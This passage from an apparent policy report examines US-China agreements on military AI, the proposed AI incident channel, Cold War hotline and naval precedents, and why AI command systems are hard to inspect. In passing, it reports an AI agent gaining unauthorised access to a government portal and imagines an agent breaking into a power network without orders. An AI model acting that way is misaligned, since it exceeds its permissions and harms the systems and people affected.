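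The landmine and cluster-munition treaties were negotiated quickly largely because unwilling states, including the United States, Russia and China, stayed out of both. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have since left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia, which was never bound by it. Løvold thinks that states serious about autonomous weapons should now negotiate outside the CCW too, and the majority in the General Assembly is large enough to start a negotiation. That could produce a treaty by 2028 and might make autonomous weapons harder to defend in public. It would do less to restrain command systems, because the states with the most advanced ones could ignore it and their rivals would take a real risk by obeying it.

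For autonomous weapons, lack of will probably explains more of the delay than technology does. Russia would still have had its veto in Geneva if AI had stopped improving in 2023, and it was already voting against the much milder resolution of that year. The United States changed its vote on military AI between 2024 and 2025, a short time even in this field, but one that included a change of president.

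For command software, the pace of change explains more of the delay. Governments can't be blamed for failing to discuss in 2016 what language models would do in a headquarters. Progress also affects which limits governments are willing to accept. The Pentagon would have given up little by limiting Maven in 2018, but after the Iran war it would be restricting a system that commanders have used in combat and praised. Negotiations therefore get a little harder with each year that passes without a rule, even if nobody's opinion of the laws of war has changed.

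The slow talks have still had some value. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, said at Tsinghua University in Beijing in mid-2026 that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. But he thought states broadly agreed that the laws of war apply to AI, that humans must keep control over the use of force, and that AI should stay out of nuclear command and control (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*).

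The last of these principles goes further than American practice, since Strategic Command already uses AI to interpret data, so the agreement may be less substantial than it sounds. Geiss also suggested that scientists define technical thresholds that states would agree not to cross, and he wanted the United States and China to discuss this with each other. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese senior colonel at the same event, said the two countries should lead on the rules and not wait for Europe.

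## What have the United States and China agreed so far?

The United States and China have publicly agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons, a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says their presidents have also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but the official Chinese account of the presidents' meeting does not mention this. As published, these agreements would not require either side to change the command software it is building.

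### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese government's account describes a "constructive exchange of views" on risks and governance. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a matter of national security. China saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done.

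The first commitment came six months later, in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the commitment. It covers only the decision itself, so a president would still be keeping to it if software interpreted the warning data and drafted the list of strikes, and the president had five minutes to pick one.

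Little happened for the next year and a half. China raised AI when Donald Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, but CNAS (2026) reports that the two sides did not discuss it in depth or follow it up. They announced a new dialogue after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 and held the first session in September. By then economic officials had taken charge, who can discuss commercial AI models but do not run command centres. Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as placing the session under the two countries' trade consultations.

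Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and the incident channel. The table compares both governments' wording at each stage. The September wording comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same commitment |
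| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "communication channel for SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue" and a "communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Bessent, the next day) | The two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (Xi, to Trump) |

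*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. The Chinese list of results, published a day later as Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless in itself, but it shows that each government wrote its own version of what they had agreed.

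According to the Chinese list, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This may be the most useful item for command systems, since it involves the people who would be in the command centres. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

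### Did Xi agree to what Bessent described?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent gave the television channel CNBC the description in the table. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, also quotes him as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

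A rule about "any" military decision would cover a Patriot battery in auto-fire mode, but a rule about major operations would not. The United States would have to change equipment it already uses to follow the first rule, so Bessent probably meant the second.

The Chinese account contains neither. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports Xi's remark about human control as a goal for the two countries to work towards, and the remark concerns AI in general. Xi may not have been thinking mainly of weapons. Chinese leaders also worry that AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule, so they could want human control of chatbots as much as of targeting software. In the same account, Trump called for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence".

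The two men may well have agreed to more than their governments published. But the nuclear commitment of 2024 appeared in both governments' accounts, so each can quote the other's words back to it. If an American diplomat now complained that a Chinese headquarters was letting software order attacks, the best available evidence of a promise would be a television interview with the American Treasury secretary.

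### The declaration with Russia

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on the same day for the first summit of the three countries. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the text, which has four points. The first three concern reform of the United Nations, petroleum supplies and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the presidents repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

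The declaration sets no limits and no date, and does not mention AI. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had already endorsed its best-known sentence in 1985, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes. Five nuclear powers, including Russia, affirmed it in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

China has traditionally refused to negotiate on nuclear arms until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. The one possible sign of movement was that Xi's statement before the meeting did not repeat this condition. But Trump told Fox News the same morning that when he asks China to stop building weapons, the Chinese ask whether he will give up 2,000 of his, so China may still be insisting on cuts in private.

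A three-way dialogue could still be useful for command systems, because Russia has not made the commitment that Biden and Xi made in Lima. If Putin made the same commitment, the three largest nuclear powers would share at least a minimal rule on AI and nuclear launch.

### Incidents, major actions and involvement

In remarks the Treasury released on 11 November, Bessent said the incident channel would carry prompt notices of serious incidents involving each country's models. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the governments also plan to share good practice in testing models before release, and that Bessent gave no starting date. He has not said publicly what makes an incident serious. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements also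 leave out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

Three invented cases show how much depends on the definition:

- An American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company's network without orders from anyone.
- Targeting software in a Chinese headquarters mistakes an American supply ship for a destroyer, and the fleet goes on alert.
- An American warning system reports a missile launch that did not happen, and staff find the error after six minutes.

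The first looks like the kind of event Bessent has in mind. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, and the September agreement followed weeks of public alarm about AI acting on its own. The other two matter more for escalation, but reporting them would mean admitting a fault in a secret system to the rival most able to exploit it. Unless the two governments settle in advance that the agreement covers such faults, military officers probably won't report them.

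The side that receives a warning also needs a way to check it. A message such as "our software has malfunctioned, please disregard the drones" could be true, or it could be the first step of an attack. The officer who reads it might check through a direct line to the unit concerned, or by seeing whether the drones turn back within five minutes as promised. The message could also arrive too late to prevent damage if it takes an hour to pass through two economic ministries while the two headquarters are answering each other's alerts every ten minutes.

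The Shenzhen understanding is even vaguer. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work. On the first day of the Iran war, for example, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets. If the "major military operation" was the whole campaign, a president's single order to begin it would satisfy Bessent's rule, and software could choose every target afterwards. If each strike counted, a person would have to be involved in every one, but an officer who looked at each target for ten seconds might still meet the requirement. American commanders say that humans already approve their strikes, so they could probably comply with either reading without changing anything.

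American and Chinese experts have found it hard to agree on terms. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought them together for unofficial talks on AI in national security. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) explains that the two teams wrote parallel lists of definitions, one American and one Chinese, so that each could see exactly what the other meant. A year later they still had no common list, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025). The Chinese experts had begun to spell out what "meaningful human control" requires, but the American terms did not include the phrase.

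### Confidence-building or arms control?

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, the international security scholar Erica Lonergan (2026) classes the September agreements as confidence-building measures, meant to make accidental escalation less likely. She thinks people should judge them by a more modest standard than arms control. She observes that the dialogue and the channel would not slow either country's AI work or change the balance between them, and that they include no verification or enforcement.

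In her account, both governments want the military advantages of AI but fear what it could do to nuclear decisions. A 2021 Chinese position paper warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation". A channel was probably easier to agree on because it lets both governments act on that fear without giving up the advantages.

Her classification fits the channel better than it fits the statements on human control. A promise not to let software decide on nuclear use limits how a state may use a technology, and such limits are a form of arms control even when nobody can check them. The understanding that Bessent described two weeks after her article would be another such limit if China confirmed it.

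A channel may be enough to reassure two states in a stag hunt. It would not change the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, but it could still stop an accident from turning into a war.

### The hotline and the navies

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled that his embassy sent its telegrams through Western Union, which collected them by bicycle. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow. It used teletypes, which printed written messages, rather than telephones. Officials preferred text because interpreters could translate it carefully and leaders had to think before they replied. Operators tested the link every hour.

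The hotline between Washington and Moscow had its first major use in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson on the first morning, and the two exchanged about 20 messages in six days. When Israeli forces mistakenly attacked the American ship *Liberty*, aircraft took off from American carriers to help it, and Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were in the air. Without that message, Soviet officers might have thought the United States was entering the war. But Kosygin also used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson responded by moving his fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

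The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been following, blocking and sometimes hitting each other. In 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days, and in 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American carrier. The agreement barred captains from aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in mock attacks, and required them to use agreed signals when manoeuvring close by. If one navy thought the other had broken a rule, it complained through the naval attachés, and admirals reviewed the complaints at an annual meeting.

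The number of serious incidents fell, and the annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had ended most other contacts. The agreement did not prevent every incident, and in 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea. It also never limited the size of either navy, and both kept building ships.

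| | Hotline, 1963 | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | AI incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | The two leaders | The two navies | Not announced |
| When they use it | Whenever a leader chooses | When a ship or aircraft breaks a listed rule | After a "serious" incident, so far undefined |
| What follows | A reply from the other leader | A complaint, then an annual review | Not announced |

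The hotline could work without definitions because two leaders decided for themselves what was worth a message. The naval agreement needed definitions because thousands of officers had to follow it. A captain could also see and photograph a violation. AI incidents are likely to start far below the level of a president, so the new channel needs rules more like the navies'. Those rules would have to cover behaviour that the other side can observe, because an American crew cannot see whether a Chinese headquarters has let its software skip a check. For example, the two militaries might announce exercises with drone swarms in advance, or agree never to send an uncrewed aircraft within a certain distance of the other's ships without an operator who can answer the radio.

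### When nobody answers

The United States and China have military telephone links and have agreed rules for encounters at sea and in the air. The links have often failed during crises. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot, and for hours the American ambassador could not get senior Chinese officials to take his calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere.

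These refusals have political causes rather than technical ones. Chinese officers can rarely speak for their government until the party leadership has settled its position, which takes time. Chinese officials have also long suspected that crisis lines mainly make it safer for American ships and aircraft to patrol near China. They also use silence to show displeasure. After the House speaker, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues. It resumed them more than a year later, when Xi met Biden in California.

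China has also declined to continue talks on nuclear arms control, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. The two countries last met on the subject in November 2023. China would be similarly tempted to suspend an AI channel during a crisis over Taiwan, when officers would need it most.

The two militaries agreed on rules for encounters in 2014, but these have not worked very well either. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade.

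Disagreements within the Trump administration were also slowing progress in mid-November on the crisis communication memorandum that the two militaries had promised in September, according to *South China Morning Post* sources cited in a Russian summary, Церковный (2026), *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the memorandum was signed, that the incident channel was open, or that the AI session due in November had taken place. Officials may have counted the Shenzhen summit as that session.

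### What could they do next?

Experts in both countries have made many proposals, which differ mostly in how ambitious they are. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose a modest exchange of technical practice on problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems. They would exclude the most contentious subjects, including export controls, and anything resembling arms treaty negotiations. They also want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts, a lesson they draw from the stalled Geneva talks of 2024.

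Many Chinese proposals are similarly cautious. A Tsinghua scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggests technical exchanges, common terminology and joint exercises on AI emergencies. Tsinghua CISS, the centre that works with Brookings, would begin with talks on the misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists. Both governments can easily agree to oppose such misuse, but the talks would hardly cover command systems. They are still relevant because a cyberattack by a criminal's AI, or by a malfunctioning one, might look like an attack by a state. If the two governments learned to tell these apart quickly, they would be less likely to retaliate by mistake.

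Other proposals bear more directly on command centres. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026) paired an American and a Chinese view of steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. CNAS has suggested that Trump reaffirm the Lima commitment and refer the subject of AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts. An article in Breaking Defense (2025) proposes extending the commitment to other nuclear powers and having officials work out how to implement and verify it.

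The working-level talks are probably the best of these, because they could move from the word "control" to specific practices. Experts could ask, for instance, whether each side keeps two separate sources of warning data, and whether an officer can look at both without the AI's summary. Neither side would need to reveal its software. A joint exercise would be a good second step. Officials from both countries could spend a day rehearsing the false missile warning described above, and would learn who answers the phone, in which language, and how long it takes.

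Frequent contact may matter as much as the agenda. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. The American and Soviet admirals had such a habit and met every year, whether or not their countries' leaders were on good terms.

### Do the talks give cover for racing?

A sceptic could say that the talks let both governments look responsible while they carry on as before, and there is some evidence for this. In September prominent people in technology and politics called for tighter rules on AI. Trump at first dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, and the Chinese leadership called similar warnings fearmongering meant to help America. Within weeks the two governments had a dialogue they could cite. Neither has announced that it will test command software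 for longer or field it later, and Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models made no exception for anything agreed with China.

After Shenzhen, Bessent said that human involvement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Earlier that week, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips. In May, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. He also said Washington would spread "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" to the world. A Chinese official who read those remarks might well see the dialogue as another Baruch Plan, in which the leading state writes the rules.

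The talks did not replace anything better, which weakens the objection. No treaty on command software was close to completion, and the General Assembly's resolutions had not slowed either country. The 1963 hotline agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union also counts against the objection. It did not stop the nuclear build-up, which went on for another two decades, but the two governments still signed the test ban less than two months later.

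Talks do become an excuse for inaction if officials cite them as a reason to refuse anything firmer, or if they take place only at summits. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Publishing Bessent's sentence there in identical words would require almost no concession from either government, and their diplomats could then start negotiating what "involved" means.

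## Why is a command system harder to inspect than a missile?

Even if American and Chinese diplomats agreed on what it means for a person to be "involved" in a military decision, each government would still want to know whether the other's officers were following the rule. The obvious way to check is to send inspectors to the rooms where those officers work. Missile inspectors mostly have to count missiles, but inspectors in a command centre would have to learn how the host makes decisions in war, and few generals would willingly show that to a rival.

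### Too little access, or too much

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 percent of its output, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019). Two rivals who both spend heavily and end up level would have been better off agreeing to spend less. The paper argues that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why they don't, is incomplete, because a state could prove its honesty by letting the other side look wherever it liked. It argues that states also hold back because inspectors who can see whether a state is cheating can often see other things too, such as where a base is weakly defended.

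In one model of arms control, a host state could arm in secret, and its rival tries to find out whether it has. A deal must give the rival enough access to deter the host from cheating, but not so much that the rival would gain more by attacking with what its inspectors had learned than by keeping the deal. If deterring cheating requires more access than the host can safely give, the two states cannot make a deal.

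The minimum depends on what the host could gain and lose. Suppose a secret attempt to arm costs the host *k*, works with probability *λ*, and brings a gain of *G* if it works. The host loses the benefit of the deal, *S*, if the attempt works, because the rival then sees the new weapons. It also loses *S* if the attempt fails but the rival detects it, which happens with probability *τ*. Leaving out the model's discount for future payoffs, the host has no reason to cheat if:

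[*λ* + *τ*(1 – *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* – *k*

As an invented example, suppose the host loses 1 point by making an attempt, which works 20 percent of the time. Success is worth 40 points and the deal is worth 10. The host expects a net gain of 7 points from trying, so deterring it takes at least a 70 percent chance of losing the deal. To create that risk, the rival has to detect about 63 percent of failed attempts. Suppose also that the rival would turn on the host once its inspectors had learned enough to do more than 10 points of harm.

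| Access | Mobile missiles: detection | Mobile missiles: harm to host | Command software: detection | Command software: harm to host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| Announced visits | 65% | 4 | 20% | 8 |
| Visits at short notice | 80% | 9 | 40% | 15 |
| Inspectors always present | 95% | 20 | 70% | 40 |

Either kind of visit would support a deal on the missiles, but neither would support one on the command software. Only permanent inspectors would detect enough cheating on the software, and they would expose the host to four times the harm it could safely accept.

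According to the model, if giving inspectors access did no military harm, rivals could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, each state would see any cheating by its rival at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal.

Arms control between the world wars offers some support for the theory. The leading naval powers limited their battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies and newspapers could follow the work. They did not agree on similar limits for aircraft or armies, which would have required inspections. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

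Iraq is a closer parallel to a command centre. Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. They wanted access to his palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so he had good reason to keep inspectors out. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. China's leaders could refuse to show foreigners how their headquarters work for reasons unrelated to cheating, such as distrust of their own officers, and Washington could draw the same wrong conclusion.

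Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off. Early in the INF Treaty talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then decided it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The two sides settled for narrower access, which included a factory sensor that could detect a banned missile without revealing the designs of other missiles.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in some very large races, but the figure doesn't show how much of the spending it caused. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. Coe and Vaynman would attribute much of that politics to the trade-off, because governments refuse inspections intrusive enough to satisfy the other side's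 hawks. That explanation fits the 1963 dispute over test inspections better than it fits Stalin, who probably wanted a bomb regardless of what inspectors might see.

### Technologies that look alike and turn up everywhere

In 2023 Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, asked why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They compared 24 military technologies on two scales. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military versions from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second, which they call integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. An inspector is likely to come across more unrelated secrets when a technology is widely used.

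| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions look different | Long-range missiles since about 1970: best prospects for a limit | Warships: limits possible with little or no access |
| Military and civilian versions look alike | Nuclear material: limits possible with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and, since about 1970, spacecraft: almost no limits |

Missiles were not always so easy to identify. When the United States proposed a freeze on them in 1964, the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and for spaceflight. The Americans therefore asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open pads, and the Americans stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to better satellites. The better satellites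 and the new physical differences probably both helped, since satellite photographs could replace inspections only if missiles and space rockets looked different.

American and Soviet negotiators tried several times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons that attack satellites, but they never agreed on a ban. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it, so the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a full ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much about American space systems.

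AI-enabled command systems seem to belong with spacecraft in the bottom right of the table. A language model that drafts bombing plans runs on the same kind of chips as a civilian model, and since the Pentagon's agreements of May 2026 the two may be the same model. The technology is also spread throughout the force, so inspecting every user of Maven would take inspectors through much of the American military.

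Vaynman and Volpe expect AI in general to fall into this "dead zone", but they are extrapolating from 24 cases, all of them weapons or the platforms that carry them. They deliberately left out supporting technologies such as communications. Their scales also work badly for nuclear launch networks, which have one purpose and no civilian version and so, by those scales, should be easy to limit. Integration measures the other secrets inspectors might find, but in a launch centre the thing they have come to inspect is itself among the state's most dangerous secrets.

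### What the inspectors would look for

Missile inspectors can often measure what they need to know. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* explains that inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. The same article argues that nobody has a method for verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

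Even a good test would soon be out of date, because a state with no wish to cheat would still change its software after inspectors leave. If an army adopted a new model every month, an annual inspection would cover one version in twelve. A rival also needs better detection when cheating is faster. In the invented example, if quick updates raised a secret attempt's chance of success from 20 to 25 percent, the rival would have to detect 87 percent of failed attempts instead of 63 percent.

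The purpose of the software can be just as hard to establish. An officer might ask a model to rank 40 sites by how soon the available aircraft can reach them. The same model could rank villages that need drinking water or bridges that the air force intends to bomb. Inspectors would have to read the list to know which, and a list of bridges would show them part of the war plan.

A limit on missiles applies to objects that already exist, while a rule about who decides applies to what officers would do in a crisis that may never have happened. Inspectors could watch an exercise, but officers who know that foreigners are watching will probably take their time over each target. The software might also behave differently under pressure, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's simulated crises when it faced a deadline. Even the host government can't be sure how its officers will treat a machine's advice once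 their base is under attack. It could sincerely promise to follow the rule and still have no way to prove that it would.

Inspectors would also have to search everywhere to prove that there are no forbidden programs, whereas finding one is enough to prove a violation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this unequal burden of proof among the main challenges, although it also argues that AI verification may be workable. If ten of a network's 1,000 servers run a forbidden program, inspectors who check 100 servers at random have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. If only one server runs it, the chance falls to 10 percent.

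For some rules, proof of compliance would be valuable to an enemy. If inspectors confirmed that a Chinese headquarters always takes at least ten minutes to approve a strike, American missile crews would know that they were safe from its strikes if they moved within nine minutes of being seen. A sensor at a missile factory can show only whether a missile is banned or allowed and hide everything else. That approach wouldn't work at the headquarters, because inspectors would need to confirm the minimum approval time, which is what the host most needs to hide.

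### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thinks these problems make one another worse. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Both could keep developing AI, but each would have some warning of what the other was doing.

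He describes a loop in which a state that fears espionage restricts the data it shares, leaving its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's government use that uncertainty to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and so increases the fear of espionage. Better analysis can make this worse, because the AI that finds a forbidden training run can also work out secrets from harmless-looking records. The inspected state has to consider what future systems might learn from the data, as well as today's.

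The same thing could happen with command systems. Suppose two armies exchange weekly counts of how often their officers reject the software's recommendations, to show that people are still checking them. A sudden rise in the total number of decisions might reveal preparations for an attack, especially alongside satellite images of busy airfields. One army therefore delays its reports by six months. Its rival can no longer detect a violation in time, so the rival's politicians demand the original records, which include the targets.

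But the INF talks show that the loop can run in reverse, because narrower inspections made that treaty acceptable. Daley similarly proposes monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the host check what the other side has collected. He says it is conjecture whether this could work against a determined state, and he expects it to slow the loop rather than stop it.

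This only helps if both states want mutual warning. Daley thinks that is plausible if both expect to keep developing AI, neither believes a small lead will become permanent, and the burden of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. If a lead could be decisive, the leader would have little reason to warn its rival.

Command systems meet this condition only in part. Bresnick and his colleagues expect any technical lead that the American or Chinese military gains over the other to be short, which should make warning more attractive to both. But commanders value surprise, and an army that can find launchers faster than its enemy realises has good reason to hide it. Governments have more to gain from warning about nuclear launch, because each would want to know if the other had begun to let software decide whether to launch. The incident channel that the United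 States and China announced in September 2026 suggests that they want some warning, though it does not commit either to any monitoring.

### How much checking is enough?

Supporters of arms control can reply that inspectors don't have to catch everything. In the 1970s American officials asked for "adequate" verification, meaning the ability to detect any violation large enough to matter militarily in time to respond. The Reagan administration demanded "effective" verification instead, which the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* describes as a stricter test with more emphasis on inspectors. But the two standards had much in common. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, which defended the INF Treaty, explains effective verification as the ability to detect militarily significant violations "in time to respond as necessary". Panda describes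 a similar aim for inspections of civilian nuclear power, which are meant to give timely warning if a state diverts a significant quantity of weapons-usable material.

Coe and Vaynman's model supports this reply. In the model, a deal never needs perfect monitoring, and it needs less as cheating becomes less valuable. A limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less checking than a complete ban, since one hidden bomb matters much less when the other side has 100. In the invented example, if success were worth 20 instead of 40, the rival would have to detect only about 13 percent of failed attempts. Announced visits to the command centre would then be enough, and their harm would be within the limit.

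No instrument can settle how much risk is acceptable. Daley cites Nancy Gallagher, a historian of verification, on an argument over secret nuclear tests in which both sides had real technical points, but the science could not settle how much risk to take. A state can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. Opponents of a complete test ban assumed that this would be fairly easy and said that any chance of it made a ban unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the other signs of a test.

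Detecting a violation in time is also useless if nobody acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American research institute, argues that Washington tends to overlook violations of an agreement in order to preserve it, and keeps observing the limits long after its opponents have stopped. The Krasnoyarsk radar case partly supports this. The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty for years while the dispute continued, but the Soviet Union eventually dismantled the radar. Panda and McKeon see a benefit even in limited verification, because states that know less about each other are more likely to plan for the worst. A Chinese planner who could check even a few American claims about Maven might feel less need to match the rest.

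The "adequate" standard is hard to apply to command software mainly because of the time it allows for a response. One headquarters skipping a few checks in peacetime matters little, but the whole army could do the same overnight on the eve of a war. Inspectors who came every 30 days would arrive, on average, about 15 days after the change. The standard works better for changes that take months, such as building data centres or rewiring a launch network.

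A rule against letting software order a nuclear launch might need less checking than a limit on targeting software, because states have less to gain by breaking it in secret. An automatic system for retaliation deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. Yet in the 1980s the Soviet Union secretly built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering retaliation if its leaders were killed. A rival could also learn how to disable a launch centre from a single visit, so a state might refuse inspections even if the rule needed little checking.

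## What could inspectors check, and what would it prove?

Inspectors could learn a good deal about a rival's large data centres but much less about how its officers make decisions. An agreement on command systems might limit either the computing or the decision-making. The table lists four rules that states could adopt and where the evidence of compliance with each would be.

| Rule | Where the evidence would be |
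|---|---|
| An officer approves every strike, after ten minutes with the original sensor data | Approval records, the design of the software, officers' memories |
| AI plays no part in the decision to launch nuclear weapons | The design and wiring of launch equipment, written procedures, crews' memories |
| States announce large training runs in advance, or keep them below a cap | Buildings, electricity use, chips, computer records |
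| States limit the computing capacity that serves military command | Chips and computer records, mostly at secret sites |

An approval rule leaves almost nothing for a rival to see from outside. If each approval took ten minutes, approving the roughly 1,000 American strikes on the first day of the Iran war would have taken about 167 hours of work, which seven posts staffed around the clock could do in a day. So even a rival that counted every explosion would not know whether anyone had followed the rule.

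For nuclear launch, the evidence so far consists mainly of declarations. Biden and Xi made one in Lima, and Russia told a 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Inspectors can't check a phrase like that, but they might be able to check a narrower rule, that no computer can send a launch order until a person has turned a key, because that depends on equipment. CSET's *AI Verification* concentrates on this kind of question, namely whether a military system contains AI and which functions the AI could command. Confirming the key rule wouldn't prove that a person had exercised judgment, because an officer could turn the key whenever the software recommended it.

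A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. Many proposals limit its size, partly because nothing better is available. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say an ideal agreement would restrict dangerous systems directly, but the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for that, so they use the amount of computation as a stand-in. The largest runs occupy thousands of chips for months, so they leave more evidence than anything else in the table.

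Command software can run on far fewer chips than it takes to train a large model, because answering officers' questions requires much less computing. If one chip could serve 100 officers, a force with 10,000 officers using the software would need 100 chips.

### Finding the data centres

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of large-scale AI into four questions. Inspectors would ask whether a state ran the computations it declared, whether those computations followed the rules, whether its known data centres did anything else, and whether it has undeclared data centres. They would need to be able to answer all four, because a state could use any gap to cheat.

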